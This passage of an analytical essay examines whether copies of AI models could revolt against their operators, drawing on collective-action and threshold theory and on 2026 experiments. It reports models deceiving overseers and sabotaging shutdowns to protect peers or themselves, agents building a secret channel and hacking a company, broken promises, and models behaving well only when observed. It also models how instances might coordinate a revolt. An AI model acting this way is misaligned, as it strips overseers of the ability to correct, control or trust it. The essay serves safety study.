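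The essay's author replies that most goals are easier to reach through trade than through crime. An AI that wanted only paperclips could buy them openly, and it would make none while switched off. The commenter thinks the author underestimates how much human cooperation depends on psychology. Most people rarely consider murdering a business partner because they badly want to fit in, and an AI may not share that wish. If it doesn't, evidence that trade pacifies people may not apply to machines, even though the formal version of the theory covers any agent with goals.

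### Paying and punishing managers

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, June 2026) examines how language models respond to changes in incentives rather than to how they are treated. In the experiment, groups of five agents play a game in which each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in, so it earns the most by keeping everything, although all five do better if everyone contributes.

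In most versions, one agent is the manager, who sees what each agent contributed and can reward or punish that agent. The agents can talk in public and in private, and in some versions they elect the manager every five rounds. The researchers tested six models, all older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them to maximize their own earnings.

When the manager's job came with a salary, private deals for votes became more common. Three models that had made none began to make them, and the two that already made them made more. GPT-4o never made any. When holding the job meant losing tokens instead, deal-making fell. Among deals that the researchers could trace from promise to outcome, the agents honored only 18%. The game had no courts, so the low rate is at least consistent with Salib and Goldstein's view that bargains need enforcement.

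The researchers also compared public punishment, where everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why, with anonymous punishment, where the target saw only that it had lost tokens. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises about their contributions under public punishment and a few under anonymous punishment. DeepSeek broke none in either version, and Qwen broke about a fifth in both. The versions differed in how much the agents knew about the manager's actions, and the manager could see every contribution in both. Seyedin and colleagues nevertheless describe the increase in broken promises as an effect of reduced accountability.

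The small differences may not mean much. The researchers ran each version only five times and did not estimate how much results varied by chance. Gemini contributed something 96% of the time in one version with no manager and no talking, but 55.5% of the time in another that was apparently identical. One of the paper's most striking claims is that Grok went from contributing 16% of the time to 100% once a manager could punish it. But the agents in that version could also talk to each other, and talking without a manager brought Grok to about 95%.

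The experiment provides no direct evidence about revolt, because nobody mistreated these agents and they could remove a manager only by voting. It suggests that a change in rewards can lead agents to scheme even when they have no grievance. But their instructions were to pursue their own earnings, so they may have been following orders rather than acting on goals of their own.

A similar game could test the revolt condition. The researchers could let an agent try to seize the manager's job, tell it the exact chance of success, and set the payoffs at 100 tokens for success, 0 for failure and 20 for staying put. An agent that cared only about its expected tokens would start to revolt when the chance passed 20%. The manager would also insult the agent in half of the games, without changing any payoff. If insulted agents revolted at 10%, the insult would be acting as G, and mistreatment would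 matter beyond its effect on what the agent stood to lose.

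## Collective action among people and among copies of a model

The calculation of when revolt is worthwhile treats the rebels as a single actor, but in real groups each person decides whether to join, and most would rather someone else took the risk. Theories of collective action offer explanations for why enough people sometimes act anyway. These theories assume that members are separate individuals, each with memories and something to lose, and instances of one AI model may not fit that description.

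### Leaving it to the others

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand neighbors, agreement fails because each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The larger group faces the free-rider problem, in which each member gains from a common effort whether or not he contributes, so too few do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Mancur Olson wrote the first book about it, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a group's behavior can't be predicted by adding up its members' interests, as social theorists had done, because people can share a strong interest and do nothing about it.

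Suppose a successful revolt would benefit each of a thousand farm workers by 100 units, and the risk and effort of joining are a burden of 20 units. Each worker who joins raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, so the expected benefit to that worker from joining is 0.05 units, far less than the burden, and the worker stays home. If all of them reason this way there is no revolt, although a revolt by everyone would have had a 50% chance of success and an expected benefit of 50 units to each. In a group of two, where each could raise the chance by 25 percentage points, the expected benefit of joining would be 25 units, and both would join.

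Olson's solution was to give a private benefit to people who take part, as a union does when it offers members cheaper insurance. A rebel leader can promise a share of the loot, or punish people who stay home.

People often contribute without such incentives because they want others' approval and want to think well of themselves. These motives weaken as groups grow. Some people also hold back even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate the idea of being exploited. So the theory explains why revolts are rarer than grievances, but it isn't enough on its own to predict which groups will revolt.

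The free-rider problem could arise among any agents with separate interests, however they feel about their treatment and even if they feel nothing.

### One broken window

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered people who would join a riot only once enough others had. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join first.

Granovetter describes 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. Granovetter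 imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which means that everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part.

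Granovetter also modeled crowds whose thresholds formed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, only a few people rioted. As he spread them out while keeping the same average, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. A wider spread meant that more people were willing to go first and more were willing to follow them.

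Chance also affects how many people riot. If a city's thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99% and a crowd of 100 gathers at random, there is a 37% chance that it contains nobody willing to start and a 14% chance that it has one instigator but nobody willing to go second. About half of such crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city. Kuran's account of why revolutions surprise everyone relies on a similar cascade.

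In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or hanging back, with an average error rate of 3%. They set the spread of thresholds at the critical value of 12.2, at which only about a quarter of crowds had become full riots without errors. With errors, all the crowds of 100 became full riots within 25 rounds and all the crowds of 1,000 within 10, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. In a large crowd, somebody is likely to join early by accident and bring the count up to a threshold that would otherwise not have been reached.

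Both papers are mathematical, and neither tests its model against actual riots. They also take people's thresholds as given. Mistreatment might lower a person's threshold, but so might boredom or a belief that the police have left.

### Who joins a protest

Psychologists have studied what makes individuals willing to protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined results from 182 samples of people. It examined perceived injustice, efficacy (the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together) and identity (how strongly a person identifies with the group).

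| Predictor | Average correlation with collective action |
|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 |
| Identity | 0.38 |

These correlations are much stronger than the 0.11 that Smith and colleagues found for relative deprivation, but the two reviews measured different things. Van Zomeren and colleagues included experiments, which Smith and colleagues left out, and counted approving of a protest or intending to join one as well as taking part. Smith and colleagues also counted many outcomes besides protest. When studies measured behavior, including self-reported behavior, the average correlations fell to between 0.21 and 0.30.

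Measures of felt injustice, such as anger on the group's behalf, had an average correlation of 0.49 with collective action, compared with 0.34 for judgments of unfairness that didn't mention feelings. The 0.34 correlation might mean that judgment without feeling is enough to motivate protest, which would matter for machines. But people who say their treatment is unfair may also be angry about it, even if they aren't asked about anger.

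In the best-fitting model, identity increased protest both directly and by strengthening people's sense of injustice and efficacy. This suggests one way around the free-rider problem, since people who identify strongly with a group may count its gains as their own. Identity also predicted action equally well whether the group's disadvantage was built into society or came from a single event, such as a rise in tuition fees, while injustice and efficacy predicted action less well when the disadvantage was built in. If AI systems have a disadvantage, it is presumably built in, so on this evidence we should pay particular attention to which group, if any, they identify with.

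Van Zomeren and colleagues studied things like petitions and demonstrations. Their results may not apply to revolt, where the risks are far greater.

### When the members are copies

The free-rider problem depends on one member's choice having little connection with anyone else's. This condition doesn't hold for two instances of the same model. If they had the same context and no randomness in how they chose words, they would do exactly the same thing. In practice their contexts differ and their word choices involve some randomness, but they are still far more alike than two farm workers.

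Suppose the thousand workers were copies certain to choose alike. Either all would join, and each would give up 20 and get 50, or none would. Joining now looks better. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, because one copy's choice is only evidence of the others' choices, not a cause of them. But the copies would act alike whichever side of that argument they took, so correlation makes joint action easier without any copy having to trust another.

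The copies might also want the same thing. If each instance wanted the same outcome in the world, such as the survival of its weights, it would have no private interest to protect and would care no more about harm to itself than about harm to another instance. If each wanted its own session to continue, their interests would conflict much as the workers' do. Identical weights can produce either kind of goal, so copies of a model don't necessarily have shared interests.

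Similar instances should also have similar thresholds, so they will tend to join all together or not at all. If every instance joins once ten others have acted, nine first movers recruit nobody, but a tenth is enough to bring in all the rest. In Granovetter's square, people had different thresholds, so a riot could stop at 6 people or at 60.

But bunched thresholds don't make revolt likely, because they also remove the unusual individuals who would start one. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1, meaning that each member will act once one other person has. The members are very willing to act, but none of them does because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

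### Ten thousand instances

For example, suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of acting against the company on a given day without any example to follow. The company will have 10 first movers a day on average, and between 4 and 17 on most days. Suppose also that all the other instances can see them and have the same threshold.

| Threshold of the other instances | Chance that enough first movers appear |
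|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

On an average day, with ten first movers, a cascade follows only if the others' thresholds are 10 or less. Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 makes a near-certain revolt very unlikely, although an instance that waits for 20 others hardly seems more loyal than one that waits for 5. Thresholds may also be shares of the group rather than fixed numbers, a distinction Macy and Evtushenko stress. If each instance waits until 1% of the others have acted, a cascade needs about 100 first movers.

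The other instances must also be able to see the first movers. Suppose the company divides its instances into sealed groups of 100. A group would then almost never reach a threshold of 10. Even if every instance needed only one example, 9.5% of the groups would contain a first mover, so about 950 instances would act instead of 10,000. An instance that talks to a single user ordinarily sees no other instances.

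All these figures assume that each instance has a separate 0.1% chance of acting, but copies might share a single chance. At the extreme, all 10,000 would act at once with a 0.1% chance, and otherwise none would. The average is still ten a day, but the instances don't have to see each other act, and dividing them into groups doesn't prevent this. An update that puts the same misleading instruction into every context could set them all off. A human crowd can also hear the same broadcast, but people will react in more varied ways. Real instances probably fall somewhere between fully separate chances and a single shared one, and nobody can tell where from the average rate of misbehavior.

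Having many instances can also help the company. If each of the 10,000 instances has a separate 0.1% chance of reporting a plot it can see, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 22,000. A revolt may need more than ten rebels to start, but a single report may be enough to stop it. Enslaved people on Southern plantations knew that a message meant to recruit followers could also reach an informer. But if the instances share a single 0.1% chance, so that either all of them report or none do, there may be no informer.

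Developers can also look for a rare tendency in advance by replaying the same situation with copies of the model, which no employer can do with a workforce. About 3,000 replays give a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of runs. The method works only if the developer thinks of the right situation to replay and the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use.

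### Copies in cooperation games

Researchers have begun to test how groups of model agents share a burden. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, players kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

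If each player contributes an equal share of the target, each gives up 20 of their 40 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. That is 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. Contributing therefore gives the group a higher expected payoff only when the risk is above 50%.

When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low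 risk and its share at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues point out that copies of a model can reach the target together by following a fixed rule, so their success doesn't show that they weighed the stakes. Playing with different partners exposed the rule. The models kept contributing even when five scripted partners never did, which put the target out of reach and meant any contribution was wasted. In groups that mixed two models, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the whole group fail.

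A shared rule could make a joint revolt easier, because copies could divide the risk equally without negotiating or enforcing anything. It would also make the revolt inflexible, since agents that keep contributing to a hopeless effort would do badly against an opponent who changes tactics. And the rule would help rebels only if it led them to join, whereas models in ordinary jobs usually do the work.

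Copies can also interfere with each other when they need to do different things. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had eleven agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest a weaker model, play a game in which players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. One Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage. Two or three had none, and six did worse than the five weaker agents, apparently because they crowded into the same choice. This pilot used one pair of models and very few runs, so the result is only suggestive. A revolt in which some instances must act while others stay hidden could face the same difficulty. The company could also run another copy to predict what the rebels would do.

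Cooperation may not last if people keep replacing agents with ones that earn more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for games about shared resources, under instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. In one of the games, a cooperator gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n, where n is the group size, so the return is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. This illustrates Olson's point about group size.

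The selfish strategies were available only because the researchers had asked for them, so the result doesn't show that copies become selfish by themselves. But it suggests that the equal sharing in Huynh's game might not survive competition. Huynh and colleagues found that whether it did depended on population size. Within a single group of six, selection favored the model that contributed least. In a larger, mixed population, it favored a model that contributed exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

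### Models that protect other models

Unlike these games, the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) included an authority to rebel against. Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being asked, for example by misleading the people in charge or interfering with the shutdown. They did so most often, at rates of up to 99%, when their past dealings with it had gone well, but also to some extent when it had been uncooperative.

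Covertly preventing a shutdown is rebellion, although nobody had mistreated these models. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused instead of rebelling. It openly declined to take part and argued that its peer deserved an appeal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

The researchers don't know why the models behaved this way. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes them suggesting that models may be reluctant to do anything that seems to hurt another agent, or may show something like solidarity with other AIs. They also consider role-playing and patterns from the training text. Whether the cause is solidarity or reluctance to harm matters for revolt, because solidarity would be something like the group identity that predicts protest in people. Models that are reluctant to harm anyone might also protect each other from shutdown,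 but they should be reluctant to attack their operators too.

An online replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested solidarity by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad review. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had the AI. This is fairly good evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs, though the samples may have been too small to show a modest difference. It also suggests that the models didn't treat shutdown as killing. If they had, we would expect them to protect the AI more than a person who would only lose a job.

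The replication confirmed that models protect friendly peers more, but some of its rates differed a lot from the original ones. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they repeated their own test of Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model. Among five sizes of Qwen3.5, the smaller models tended to protect peers more, which is hard to explain by a sophisticated sense of common cause.

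Kahn reports another reason for caution. Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier examples of models scheming to save themselves came largely from instructions that stressed how important the goal was, and that the behavior almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language.

The presence of a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown 31% of the time when its context included information about a peer and 1% when it didn't. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a larger effect in a separate experiment, with increases from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o. The other models Yang tested either refused the task or complied. The peer effect isn't a cascade in Granovetter's sense, because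 the peer hadn't done anything for the model to join. Models may simply be more likely to produce a story about resistance when the scenario includes two machines.

Agents have also helped one another outside such experiments. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorized actions to help their peers. This incident appears to be the attack Suleyman described, in which the agents had no apparent grievance. But the message board is relevant to threshold theories because it let instances see what the others were doing.

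### Who would hold the grievance

It is much less clear who has the grievance when a user spends an hour abusing a language model than when someone mistreats a person. The instance that received the abuse ends with the session, and the next one starts with the same weights and no record of what happened. We could assign the grievance to any of four holders.

| Possible holder | How the mistreatment could reach it | What could end the grievance |
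|---|---|---|
| The instance | It is in the instance's own context | The end of the session |
| The persona | The character regards all instances as itself, and learns what happened to some of them | A different character |
| The weights | Training changes them, but conversations don't | Retraining |
| The line of models | Newer models read about older ones in their training text | Different training for the successors |

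If grievances belong to individual instances of a model, mistreatment produces many short-lived grievances that stay isolated from one another. This is a serious obstacle to joint revolt, though notes that pass attitudes between instances could partly remove it.

A persona could hold a grievance that no single instance has reason to hold. Runciman would call this group rather than personal deprivation. A well-treated instance might resent what people had done to other instances that it regarded as itself. It would need to know about the mistreatment, perhaps from conversations users had posted online, and to see the other instances as "us", which raises the question of identity again. The comparison between human and AI peers gives little sign that models identify with other instances in this way.

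A model's weights can store a tendency to form a grievance. Calling that tendency a grievance would be odd, because a grievance includes a judgment and the weights make no judgments until someone runs them. If training gave a model a tendency to resent being overruled, every instance would start with it, even if nobody had treated that instance badly. The grievance would then be widespread without communication between instances.

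When a developer releases successive versions of a model, one question is what each version owes the others. Kahn notes that Anthropic tells Claude it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers. This could remove one possible complaint at little cost, but it could also teach Claude that deletion is something to prevent, although Anthropic's document doesn't ask Claude to protect itself or other models. Marks and colleagues raised a similar concern that a model trained to deny that it deserves moral status might infer something the developer didn't intend.

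### What a failed revolt costs a copy

Ending an instance may not be a death, since the weights remain, thousands of other instances may be running, and the session would have ended soon anyway. So the threat of ending it may not deter it much. In the earlier calculation, revolt has a higher expected value than not revolting when the chance of success is greater than (S − L) / (W − L), where W is the value of winning, L the value of losing and S the value of not revolting. Let W be 100 and S be 20. If losing only ends a session slightly early, L might be 19, and revolt would be the better choice at any chance of success above about 1.2%.

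But an instance that cares only about its own session has as little to gain as to lose. If victory gives it only a few more pleasant minutes, W might be 21, and the chance of success would have to be above 50%. An instance that cares about its weights, or about a project that later instances will finish, might value a victory at 100. But it also has more to lose, because its developers can retrain the weights or abandon the project. If that brings L down to 0, the chance of success would have to be above 20%. The short life of an instance therefore greatly lowers the required chance of success only if the instance cares about something that will last after a victory and that its developers won't harm after a defeat.

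Copies of a model can rebel together because they share the same weights, but this also lets developers correct them all by retraining. No human ruler has had this power. After the revolts on slave ships, traders could hire bigger crews, but they couldn't change what the next captives wanted. A developer who catches one rebellious instance can study the record of what it did and adjust the weights, which changes every instance that runs on them afterward.

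The correction might not work, however. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of post-training. The summed rates of four kinds of misbehavior to protect a peer stayed roughly constant, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Moving the peer's weights without permission fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. This was ordinary post-training of a single model, not an attempt to remove the behavior. Still, a developer who had measured only the unauthorized moving of weights would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Behaving well only under observation would be worse, because it is a form of hidden dissent.

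### Working alone or in teams

How easily instances of a model could revolt together depends heavily on how companies use them. When each instance talks to one user and keeps no memory, it can't see whether others have revolted or how they fared. A revolt would then need a shared trigger that set off many instances separately. When instances work in teams with common files and messages, they can see each other act, and a grievance in one context can spread to the rest. Equal treatment by the operator wouldn't remove that risk, because peers can also recruit an instance that has no complaint of its own.

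Communication helps rebels, but it also gives informers something to report and leaves a record that people can read. It might help rebels most when there are too many messages for anyone to check, or when agents set up a channel that their operators don't know about, as OpenAI's agents did.

Researchers could measure thresholds in such teams directly, which nobody can do with a human crowd. They could give an instance a tedious, unfairly managed task and a message board on which 0, 1, 10 or 100 other agents had announced that they were refusing to continue. Varying only that number would show how many refusals it takes before the instance refuses too. Small models tend to copy what is in their context, as Gumaan found with failed tool calls, so a control group should see the same number of agents announcing something harmless, such as a change of file format. If the instance adopted the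 new format as readily as it joined the refusal, its refusal would be mostly imitation rather than a response to unfair management. Repeating the test with different personas and work histories would show whether instances of one model do have similar thresholds.
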